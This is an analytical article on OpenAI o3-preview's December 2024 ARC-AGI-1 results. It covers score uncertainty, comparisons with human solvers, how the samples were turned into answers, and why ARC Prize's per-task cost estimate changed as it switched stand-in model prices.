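# OpenAI o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1: the December 2024 scores and their cost per task

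## What was tested in December 2024, and what did o3-preview score?

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test machine reasoning. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn new things as broadly as a person can. In each puzzle, the solver infers from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. An ordinary adult can solve most of the puzzles, but language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could solve almost none until 2024. On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that runs the benchmark, announced that an unreleased OpenAI model had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI called the model o3. ARC Prize now calls it o3-preview because the o3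 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

### The puzzles

OpenAI announced the results on a livestream. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of it, includes two puzzles that the speakers worked through aloud. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, showed some example grids with gaps in them, each beside its finished version, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what was going on. Altman correctly answered that a dark blue square goes into the empty space. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid with gaps in other places, filling every gap with dark blue and leaving the other cells unchanged. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, got a harder puzzle, where the rule was to count the coloured squares inside each yellow square and draw a border of that width. Kamradt said that no AI had solved that puzzle so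 far. He also said that no other task reuses the blue-square rule. The test is meant to show whether a system can learn a new skill on the spot, and a system could solve tasks with a repeated rule from memory.

A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten colours. A typical task has three worked examples and one test grid, though a few have two or three test grids. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid because some tasks are ambiguous, as ARC Prize (2025) explained when it launched the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

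People see these puzzles as pictures, but o3-preview could handle only text, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, describes the workaround of writing each grid as digits, with a different digit for each colour.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists four sets of tasks. The training set has the 400 easiest tasks, published for practice. The public evaluation set has another 400 published tasks that are somewhat harder. ARC Prize uses a private set of 100 tasks to decide its competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests. Entries there run without internet access, which excludes commercial models because they run on their makers' servers. In mid-2024 ARC Prize therefore picked 100 more tasks by hand for testing such models. It calls this set semi-private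 because testing sends the tasks to the companies' servers, and some may leak over time.

ARC Prize meant the public and semi-private evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they are not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives scores for several systems on both sets. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 9% and 5%. Part of the gap may be due to memorization, because language models train on code from GitHub, a code-sharing site where solutions to the public tasks are posted. Part may be because the public tasks are easier. Either way, public scores tend to be too high, and the semi-private score is a better guide to how a system does on puzzles it hasn't seen.

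### The test and the scores

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on both the semi-private and the public evaluation sets. It used two levels of computing power, both chosen by OpenAI (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

ARC Prize reported the work done in tokens and samples. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces, about three quarters of a word. o3-preview writes out long reasoning before it answers, so its token count is a fair measure of how much reasoning it did. A sample is one complete run at a task, from the first token of reasoning to the answer. The low-compute configuration took 6 samples per task and the high-compute configuration took 1,024, using about 172 times the compute. The two-attempt rule still limited how many answers the model could submit. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, understood the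 procedure as a vote in which the most common answer across the samples wins, as did Interconnects.

| Set | Configuration | Score | Samples per task | Total tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | Low compute | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | High compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | Low compute | 82.8% | 6 | 111 million | not given |
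| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | High compute | 91.5% | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | not given |

ARC Prize's table labels its rows by efficiency. "High efficiency" means the low-compute run, with 6 samples, and "low efficiency" means the high-compute run, with 1,024. The table's figures work out to 335,000 tokens per semi-private puzzle, or roughly 250,000 words, even for the low-compute run.

OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily announcements, where Kamradt read out the semi-private scores with Altman and Chen. OpenAI did not release the model that day but said o3 would go on sale early in 2025. The model later released as o3 was not the one ARC Prize had tested, so outsiders have not been able to repeat the run. ARC Prize published o3-preview's attempts from the high-compute testing, which let other people study the failures.

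### What 100 puzzles can show

Scores on the 100 tasks can include fractions of a percent because, as Mitchell notes, some tasks have more than one test grid. The scores are consistent with giving each test grid an equal share of its task's one point. Under that scheme, 75.7% is 75 tasks plus two thirds of another, and 87.5% is 87 and a half tasks (calculated from the table).

Sampling error matters more. If the 100 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Calculated from the table, the margin for the low-compute score of 75.7% is about 8 points either way, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 67% and 84%. The margin for the high-compute score of 87.5% is 6 to 7 points, which is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 94%. These margins are rough,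 because ARC Prize chose the tasks by hand and the formula ignores random variation in the model's samples.

Mitchell wrote that 100 tasks are not enough for strong conclusions, which is true only when the gap between scores is small. On the livestream, Kamradt called passing 85% a major milestone and described that level as comparable to human performance. o3-preview's 87.5% is 2.5 points higher, which is well within the margin of error, so a different 100 puzzles might have put the model below 85%. But its lead over OpenAI's earlier models is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

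### Earlier scores

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. Both models answer more or less directly. OpenAI's o1, which like o3-preview reasons at length first, scored much higher. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) reproduced the livestream's chart, which put o1 at 25%, 31% and 32% on its low, medium and high settings. A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gave 20.5%, 31% and 35% for the same settings. The figures for the early version, o1-preview, differ more, at 13% on the chart and 21% in a list by Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, that Interconnects reprinted. Knoop's list also puts o1 pro, a version that uses more compute, at around 50%. Despite these discrepancies, o3-preview scored well above o1 in every source, solving three quarters of the tasks at its lower setting when the best setting of the ordinary o1 solved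 about a third.

The jump is smaller when o3-preview is compared with other people's systems. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write large numbers of candidate Python programs for each puzzle and kept the most promising. His system scored 43% on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 Kaggle competition, reached 53.5% on the private set with limited compute and no internet. In the same post as the o3-preview results, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries, which pools the answers of many programs, could score 81% on the private set. Those programs were built for this one puzzle format, so the ensemble is a weak comparison for a general-purpose model, but its score shows that by December 2024 cheap, specialised methods could together solve most of the private tasks. ARC Prize cited the 81%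 as a sign that the benchmark was nearing the end of its useful life.

### Human scores and human pay

ARC Prize's 2025 comparison gives two figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-1, 98% and 64.2%. The 98% is the share of public evaluation tasks that at least two people on a panel solved. It means that people can solve nearly every task, but we can infer very little from it about how any one person would do.

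The 64.2% comes from *H-ARC*, by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), and is an average for individuals. They recruited 946 online workers for the public evaluation tasks and gave each worker five tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each task. After two attempts, the number o3-preview had, the average was 60.2%. About a quarter of the workers dropped out before finishing, and the two-attempt average could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%, depending on how their missing answers are filled in. The workers also faced only the first test grid of each task, which made the tasks slightly easier for them. LeGris and colleagues caution that the average describes how paid internet workers do at a given rate of pay and is not a universal measure of human ability.

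Their study also casts some doubt on the label on the 98%. It found that 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts. If ARC Prize's number came from this result, it counts tasks solved by at least one person, not two. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, gives separate evidence for the private tasks, but from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task.

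Both of the main human figures come from public tasks, so the fair comparison is with o3-preview's public scores of 82.8% and 91.5%. At both compute levels, the model scored much higher than the average online worker but lower than ten workers taken together. The 85% that Kamradt cited on the livestream is a poor benchmark for either comparison. Mitchell traces it to an earlier estimate of average performance on part of the training set, which LeGris and colleagues put at 83.8%, based on only 40 tasks. Those tasks are easier than the evaluation tasks, on which the average person scores well below 85%.

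The cost of human solvers is just as uncertain. Chollet wrote that one could pay a person roughly $5 per task, and that ARC Prize had done so. ARC Prize's 2025 comparison lists $17 per task. That figure comes from its later study for ARC-AGI-2, in which it paid people $115 to $150 to attend and another $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize thinks the true limit is closer to $2 to $5. Workers in the H-ARC study got $10 for five puzzles, whether or not their answers were right, plus a possible $1 bonus. The figures differ mostly because of how the researchers recruited people, and hardly at all because of how hard the puzzles were.

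### Chollet's verdict

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, older language models learn a vast number of small routines from human text, then retrieve and run whichever one fits the prompt, so they do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones. He took GPT-3's and GPT-4's scores as evidence of this limit, because they were at or near zero and had barely changed despite years of making the models bigger. He argued that a system that solves three quarters of the semi-private tasks must be combining what it knows into something new for each puzzle. He thought o3-preview was arguably approaching human level on this kind of task.

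He also wrote that o3-preview was not AGI. Even in the larger-compute run, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that are very easy for people. He expected it to score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person with no training would still score over 95%. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

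The failures may have less to do with reasoning than this suggests. Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, examined the 34 public tasks that o3-preview missed and argued in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that grid size explains a lot. o3-preview beat the average online worker on small grids and lost to them on the largest, whereas people's success hardly depends on size. In several cases, o3-preview seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or drew a grid of the wrong dimensions. Bober-Irizar could not test o3-preview himself, so he took 39 tasks that a smaller model, o1-mini, had solved and enlarged them by duplicating every row and column, which left the rules unchanged. o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged tasks.

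That experiment complicates both parts of Chollet's verdict. If long strings of digits cause these models to fail, then some of o3-preview's failures are weak evidence of poor reasoning. But some of its gain over o1 may also come from being the first model able to keep track of grids of the size ARC uses, rather than from a new ability to adapt. Mitchell also questioned the puzzles that o3-preview got right, because a correct grid does not show that the model found the idea the puzzle's author had in mind. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout extremely well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and she wanted to see o3 try variations on the puzzles it had already solved.

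## What did 172 times more compute buy?

The extra compute went into more attempts at each puzzle. o3-preview made 6 attempts per puzzle in the low-compute configuration and 1,024 in the high-compute configuration, or 171 times as many. Its token total on the semi-private set grew by almost the same factor, 170, from 33.5 million to 5.7 billion. ARC Prize's figure of roughly 172 probably comes from unrounded counts, since a total just under 5.75 billion would round to 5.7 billion and give a ratio close to 172.

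The attempts themselves did not get longer. Dividing ARC Prize's token totals by the number of samples gives these averages:

| Set | Tokens per sample, low compute | Tokens per sample, high compute | Increase in samples | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 56,000 | 56,000 | 171 times | 170 times |
| Public evaluation | 46,000 | 23,000 | 171 times | 86 times |

On the semi-private set, an average sample ran to about 56,000 tokens, or 42,000 words, at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts at each task rather than longer ones.

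The public set does not fit this pattern. Its token total grew only 86 times, which would mean that each attempt in the high-compute run used half as many tokens, and there is no obvious reason why it would. The high-compute run may have taken 512 samples per public puzzle rather than the 1,024 in the table. At the low-compute run's 46,000 tokens per sample, 512 samples on each of 400 puzzles come to about 9.5 billion tokens, which matches the published total. This is a guess from the arithmetic. ARC Prize's post does not explain the gap, and the data it released include no low-compute attempts to compare. Whatever the cause, 172 is the wrong multiplier for the public set. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, used it on the day of the announcement to estimate the cost of the high-compute public run, and got about twice what the token counts imply.

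The samples must have run largely in parallel. A semi-private puzzle took 1.3 minutes in the low-compute run and 13.8 minutes in the high-compute run, so 171 times as many samples took only 11 times as long. If the 1,024 samples had run one after another, each would have had to produce its 56,000 tokens in 0.8 seconds. Some slowdown would be expected even with unlimited machines, because a puzzle is finished only when its slowest sample is, and the slowest of 1,024 will usually take longer than the slowest of 6.

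### The return on the extra compute

The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points with 170 times the tokens. That averages about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 1.6 points per doubling (calculated from the table). The failure rate fell by roughly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. It also fell by about half on the public set, from 17.2% to 8.5%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to the particular 100 puzzles in the semi-private set.

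Returns are logarithmic if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Going from 6 samples to 12 would then add as many points as going from 512 to 1,024, although the later step uses 85 times as many extra samples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the article that introduced o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics exam. Accuracy rises steadily as compute grows by multiples. In January 2025, ARC Prize wrote that o1 and o3 also improve logarithmically on ARC-AGI-1.

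Two scores are too few to show that o3-preview's accuracy rises logarithmically with compute, because many other curves fit them just as well. A logarithmic curve predicts about 93% for another tenfold increase in compute, but it would pass 100% after a 230-fold increase, so scores must eventually fall below it. If each tenfold increase instead removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, about a quarter, the prediction is 91%. The whole gain may also have come by the hundredth sample, with the other 900 or so adding nothing. ARC Prize published no score between 6 and 1,024 samples that could distinguish these possibilities.

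A developer can also use more compute for longer reasoning within a single attempt. In ARC Prize's tests of o1, average use rose from 7,000 tokens per puzzle at the low setting to 22,000 at the high setting, and the score rose from 20.5% to 35%, or about 9 points per doubling. The comparison with o3-preview favors o1, which had many more unsolved puzzles left to gain, and o1's returns were already shrinking at the high setting. Still, repeated sampling seems to take a lot of compute for each point gained.

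### From 1,024 samples to two answers

o3-preview could submit only two answers per test grid, so something had to choose among its samples. OpenAI disclosed the number of samples but not how it made that choice.

The simplest method is the vote that Mitchell and Interconnects assumed. Interconnects based its assumption partly on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro picks the most common of several parallel responses.

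Taking a vote among more samples can raise or lower the chance of a right answer, depending on how often the model produces the right grid. Suppose the model may submit only one answer, and on some puzzle it produces the right grid 60% of the time and one particular wrong grid the other 40%. A vote among 6 samples, with ties settled by a coin toss, picks the right grid 68% of the time, and a vote among 1,024 picks it practically always. If the percentages are reversed, a vote among 6 samples picks the right grid 32% of the time, and a vote among 1,024 practically never does. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle, the average score would be 50% however many samples the model took.

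So a vote helps only where the right answer is already the most common one, and it does harm elsewhere. Bay and Yearick (2026) find in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote's score levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, usually within a few dozen samples. If OpenAI used a vote on ARC, most of the 1,024 samples probably did not raise the score.

Voting suits ARC better than the example suggests, because the right grid can win without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a case where the correct answer appears only 20% of the time and still wins because the wrong answers all differ. A large grid can be wrong in many ways, so its wrong versions may well split the vote. With two attempts allowed, the right grid also counts if it comes second.

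The alternative to a vote is to have a second model score the finished samples and submit those it rates highest. This method can select a right answer even if it rarely appears. If the model produces the right grid 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 6 samples contains it is 6%, but with 1,024 samples it is over 99.99%. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the general point that picking the best sample benefits from any chance of a right answer, while a vote works only if the right answer is the most likely one.

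The scorer can fail to recognise the right answer, and even a perfect scorer can't choose a right answer that isn't among the samples. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured this limit on three models that answered 150 questions with 16 samples each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a right answer in only 43% of cases.

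OpenAI had used both methods on o1 before it tested o3-preview. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The last two results differ in sample count as well as method, but if votes settle as early as Bay and Yearick find, the scoring function probably accounts for most of the 10-point gap.

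OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to a disclosure for o3 itself, but it covers programming contests, not ARC. For each problem from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples, the same number as in the high-compute ARC run, and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. On problems from Codeforces, a contest website, OpenAI ranked 1,162 samples with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten.

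The scorer's results vary a lot between individual Codeforces problems. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, so ten random picks would include one 5% of the time, but the scorer ranked a correct sample first. On another problem, 7 samples were correct, and the scorer ranked none of them in the top ten.

That paper weakens the case that o3's ARC answers were chosen by a vote. In December 2024, Interconnects also attributed o3's announced Codeforces rating of 2727 to a vote. OpenAI's paper gives a nearly identical rating, 2724, and describes a scorer. OpenAI may have had a scorer for o3 by the time of the ARC test, though nothing it has published shows that it used one on ARC.

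### Search or repeated sampling?

People also disagreed about what happened inside each sample. In the post that announced the scores, Chollet guessed that o3 runs a guided search over chains of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. He compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores possible moves, estimates how good each resulting position is and searches further from the promising ones. In o3, the moves would be steps of reasoning, and a separate evaluator model would judge them.

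On this account, each chain of thought is a small program in plain language that the model puts together for one puzzle and then carries out. Chollet saw a weakness in this method, because only another model can evaluate such a program, and its evaluation may be wrong when the problem is unfamiliar. With a Python program, a computer can test it directly by running it on the puzzle's worked examples.

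Chollet called all this speculation. A month later, ARC Prize published a table that listed o3-preview's method as "search + sampling" and o1's as "no search". Search meant branching at individual steps of the reasoning, and sampling meant running whole chains in parallel. ARC Prize conceded in the same article that OpenAI's secrecy left it to speculate, but the table doesn't mark the label as speculation.

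Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought the search account was wrong. He had once believed that o1 searched as it answered, with a verifier checking each step. His post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), published shortly before the o3 announcement, explains how OpenAI could have built o1 without that search or verifier, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In this account, the model explores during training and learns to notice mistakes and try another approach, which the finished model does within one continuous stream of text.

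Lambert also argued that one could draw a chart similar to OpenAI's plot of accuracy against compute by sampling an ordinary model many times, grouping the responses by length and plotting each group's accuracy. Some readers had taken OpenAI's chart as evidence of a search that the company could turn up or down. When o3 came out, Lambert argued that only hearsay supported tree search, and that a scaled-up o1 was the simplest explanation for a model that followed o1 by about three months.

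OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said much the same. He described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training, in a thread reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3, Oh My*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* also reports that McAleese credited the larger scale of this training for o3's lead over o1. The ARC prompt was simple too. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he had written a format that looked clean, and Kamradt was surprised that it just asked for the common rule linking the input grids to the output grids.

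The token counts support Lambert's view. Chollet argued that a puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore a huge number of paths. But 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each already add up to 57 million, so the total can be explained without a search. Lambert made the same calculation and got about 55,000 tokens per stream. That is about two and a half times what o1 used per puzzle on its high setting, a believable length for a single chain of thought from a newer model.

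This does not rule out a search. Some of those 56,000 tokens could belong to branches the system abandoned, and McAleese was describing the model, not whatever software OpenAI ran around it on ARC. Chollet's guess about an evaluator was also partly right, at least for Codeforces, where OpenAI's scoring function is a model that judges o3's work. OpenAI describes it as ranking finished attempts, though, not steering the reasoning step by step. The same paper reports that o3 learned some checking strategies of its own through reinforcement learning. On hard programming problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program alongside the fast one it meant to submit and compared their outputs. Most likely, o3-preview was one model sampled many times, possibly with a scorer at the end.

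Only OpenAI could test this, by varying the number of samples and seeing where the gains stop, because no one else has the model. In April 2025, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 would not offer as much compute as the December test used.

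## How was the cost per task worked out, and why did it change twice?

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model never had a price. To estimate what the test would have cost a paying customer, ARC Prize borrowed the price of another OpenAI model as a stand-in:

cost per task = tokens used × stand-in price per token ÷ number of tasks

ARC Prize has used three stand-ins: o1 in December 2024, o1-pro from March 2025 and o3-pro since December 2025. The token counts never changed, so both changes in the published cost came from switching stand-ins. Multiplying ARC Prize's token counts by each price gives these totals, with the cost per task in brackets:

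| Run | Tokens | o1: $60 per million | o1-pro: $600 per million | o3-pro: $80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, low compute | 33.5 million | $2,010 ($20) | $20,100 ($201) | $2,680 ($27) |
| Semi-private, high compute | 5.7 billion | $342,000 ($3,420) | $3.42 million ($34,200) | $456,000 ($4,560) |
| Public, low compute | 111 million | $6,660 ($17) | $66,600 ($167) | $8,880 ($22) |
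| Public, high compute | 9.5 billion | $570,000 ($1,425) | $5.7 million ($14,250) | $760,000 ($1,900) |

The high-compute semi-private run costs 170 times as much as the low-compute one at any of these prices. How o3-preview's cost compares with that of other models or people depends on the price used.

### December 2024: o1's price

The first published costs for o3-preview match o1's price for output tokens. On the day of the announcement, Willison copied down a total of $6,677 for the low-compute public run, which works out to $60 per million tokens. OpenAI's *o1* page lists $60 per million tokens for output, the text the model writes, and $15 per million for input, the text it reads. A table that ARC Prize published in January 2025 lists o1 at $1.31 for 22,000 tokens, also about $60 per million, so ARC Prize was pricing o3-preview's tokens at the same rate as o1's. According to Interconnects,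 ARC Prize had worked with OpenAI on the estimates.

ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the high-compute run, saying OpenAI had not yet settled the pricing or which features it would offer. But its chart plotted scores against cost, so readers could estimate it roughly. Interconnects estimated about $5,000 per task from the chart by eye, rounding up. *o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at $4,000, and Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query*, reported only that it was well over $1,000. In January, ARC Prize published a figure of $3,400, the cost of 57 million tokens at o1's price.

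The high guess from the chart also inflated an estimate of how long each sample was. Interconnects divided $5,000 by o1's price and then by 1,024 samples, and got 78,000 tokens per sample, well above the true average of 56,000.

### March 2025: o1-pro's price

In March 2025, OpenAI began selling o1-pro to developers for $600 per million output tokens, ten times o1's price, as *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) reported on 20 March. Four days later, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 and a new leaderboard, and changed the listed cost of o3-preview's low-compute configuration from $20 to $200 per task.

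Mike Knoop told TechCrunch, in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana, that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of compute o3 had used while answering. He added that it was still a proxy, and that the leaderboard would keep the "preview" label until OpenAI announced a price.

Repeated sampling is a weak reason to raise the price per token, because the token counts already include every sample. SemiAnalysis reported that o1-pro makes several attempts at each question. If that is right, and o1-pro's higher price per token covers those attempts, then applying that price to all 1,024 of o3-preview's samples counts the repeated attempts twice. OpenAI's *o1-pro* page does not explain the billing in enough detail to tell. A better argument for using o1-pro's price is that o3-preview may have been a bigger model than o1, with each token costing more to produce, but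 nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it was.

Most press reports of the new high-compute cost gave $30,000 per task. Dataconomy (2025) and TechCrunch both reported a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gave the old estimate as $3,400 but the new one as "up to $30,000". The calculated cost is $34,200, so the press figure probably came from rounding the old estimate and multiplying it by ten.

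ARC Prize's own staff later published a third estimate. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in May 2025, puts the low-compute run at $200 per task and the high-compute run at $20,000. These figures imply different token prices, about $600 per million tokens for the low-compute run and about $350 for the high-compute run. The $20,000 may be only a rough order of magnitude. The January 2026 version of the paper still has both figures, although ARC Prize had replaced them on its website the month before.

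The new price also made the result look less impressive. Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, had thought that o3-preview broke away from the o1 models' trend by scoring higher for a given cost. On the revised chart it was barely above that trend, and he wrote that he was now less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. But the token counts had not changed. o3-preview's low-compute run used about 15 times as many tokens per puzzle as o1 on its high setting, so at equal token prices it cost about 15 times as much. Pricing o3-preview like o1-pro, while leaving o1's price unchanged, raised the ratio to about 150. Ord's revised view therefore depends on the assumption that an o3-preview token cost ten times as much as an o1 token.

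### December 2025: o3-pro's price

In March, ARC Prize had promised to update the costs again when OpenAI published a price for o3. OpenAI released o3 in April, but it was not the model that ARC Prize had tested, so the release did not settle the tested model's cost per task.

OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute, in June 2025. OpenAI's *o3-pro* page lists a price of $80 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of o1-pro's. ARC Prize switched to this price on 10 December 2025, which lowered the cost per task to about $27 for the low-compute run and $4,560 for the high-compute run. It did not explain why it made the change six months after o3-pro's release. The next day, in a post that Willison quoted, ARC Prize used the new high-compute figure, rounded to $4,500, to announce a 390-fold efficiency gain by a newer OpenAI model.

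ARC Prize missed a row when it updated the table. The low-compute public run is still listed at $66,772 in total and $167 per task, which are the figures at o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, they should be about $8,900 and $22. The error makes a low-compute attempt at a public puzzle seem to cost six times as much as one at a semi-private puzzle, even though it used fewer tokens. It also makes the high-compute public run seem to cost only 11 times as much as the low-compute one, even though it used 86 times as many tokens.

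The low-compute semi-private run has a smaller mismatch. Its exact cost is $26.80 per task, but it is listed as $26 in the table and $27 in the text below it.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize set a $10,000 cost limit in 2024, when it opened a public leaderboard for systems that use the internet and commercial models. It argued that with unlimited compute, anyone with a data center could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidate programs until one worked. It also offered to refund up to $2,500 of the cost of reproducing a record score, and left entrants to pay the rest to give them a reason to be efficient.

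The original rule, which Interconnects quoted, allowed $10,000 in total for 500 tasks, 400 public and 100 semi-private. At o1's price, o3-preview's two low-compute runs, with six samples per task, cost about $8,700 together. A seventh sample per task would have brought that to about $10,100, which is probably why OpenAI chose six. This is consistent with ARC Prize's description of the 75.7% as a score at its $10,000 limit.

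The March repricing caused some confusion about whether the leaderboard's cost limit applied per task or in total. Sherwood News noticed that the high-compute score was gone from the leaderboard's chart, which had a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Ord read this as a limit of $10,000 per task, and thought that the high-compute run had exceeded it when its cost per task rose from $3,000 to $30,000. That reading would explain why the low-compute run was still shown, since at o1-pro's price it cost only $200 per task but about $20,000 in total, twice the limit.

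The cost limit applies to the whole run. The original rule set a total for 500 tasks, and ARC Prize's current testing policy allows at most $10,000 for a single run on the semi-private set. The high-compute run cost $342,000 even at o1's price, far over the limit, and in December 2024 ARC Prize counted only the low-compute score as eligible for the leaderboard. So the new price did not disqualify the high-compute run, which was already ineligible. If anything, it should have disqualified the low-compute run, but ARC Prize may have let that result stand because it had qualified at the original price.

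At o3-pro's price, the low-compute semi-private run would cost $2,680, which is back within the $10,000 limit, and the high-compute run would cost about 46 times the limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has the note about systems that cost less than $10,000.

### What the retail price leaves out

ARC Prize's policy is to calculate costs from public retail prices, not from a company's own costs or profit margin, so that outsiders can check the figures. For a model on sale, the result is what a user would pay, but for o3-preview it is what a user would have paid if OpenAI had sold the model at another model's price.

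None of the published figures is OpenAI's own cost of running the test. That cost would depend on the hardware, how long the runs took and what else the machines could have been doing. OpenAI had not released its computing costs when Sherwood News asked about them in 2025, and the company did not immediately reply.

Retail prices can also change much faster than costs. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, for what Willison (2025) called "the very same model". An OpenAI employee credited ongoing optimization work, so the cost of running o3 had presumably fallen too. But it is unlikely to have fallen by 80% overnight, so at least one of the two prices was probably far from the cost.

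The released o3 would also have been a defensible stand-in. ARC Prize already counts every sample, so using o3-pro's higher price may again charge twice for repeated attempts. The high-compute run would cost $2,280 per task at the released o3's original price and $456 at its reduced price. Including the three prices ARC Prize has used, estimates for the same run range from $456 to $34,200 per task.

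The dollar figures also don't show how expensive o3-preview was per token. Interconnects argued that ARC Prize's first prices would make sense if o3's underlying model was two to five times larger than o1's. But those prices were o1's price multiplied by a number of tokens, so they aren't evidence for or against a larger model. Interconnects had other reasons to suspect one, including the compute charts on OpenAI's livestream.

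The model's apparent speed in the test is another reason to doubt that any stand-in fits. If the low-compute run's 1.3 minutes per puzzle was the actual waiting time, and each sample was a single stream of text, the model wrote each sample at about 700 tokens per second. *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, an article on the launch of o3-pro, gives o3-pro's speed as 20.7 tokens per second. OpenAI may have used exceptionally fast hardware for the test, or shared its machines among far fewer requests than usual, and either would tend to raise the cost per token. But the reported time may also be the length of the whole run divided by the number of puzzles, with many puzzles running at once, in which case it can't be used to work out the model's speed.

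### The cost of each extra solved puzzle

The cost per task is an average over all 100 puzzles, including those that o3-preview could already solve with 6 samples. To judge whether the high-compute run was worth its price, it is more useful to divide the extra money by the extra puzzles solved. At o3-pro's price:

($456,000 − $2,680) ÷ (87.5 − 75.7) ≈ $38,000 per additional puzzle

The low-compute run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved, and each additional puzzle the high-compute run solved cost about a thousand times as much. The additional puzzles cost about $29,000 each at o1's price and about $288,000 each at o1-pro's. By ARC Prize's estimates of human pay, people could have attempted all 100 puzzles for between $500 and $1,700. Ord calculated that the 1,024 attempts at a single puzzle contained about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and said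 that his 10-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes.

The figure of $38,000 per extra puzzle is based on a gain of only about 12 puzzles. If the high-compute run solved every puzzle that the low-compute run had solved, ordinary sampling error means the gain could be anywhere from 5 or 6 puzzles to 18, and the cost of each between $25,000 and $82,000. On the public set, the extra compute solved about 35 more puzzles, at a lower cost of roughly $22,000 each once the missed row is corrected.

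These are also averages over a very large increase in compute. If the whole gain came within the first 100 samples per puzzle, each extra puzzle solved cost only about $3,500, and OpenAI could have saved the other $411,000.

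## How much progress did the result show, and how fast did its price fall?

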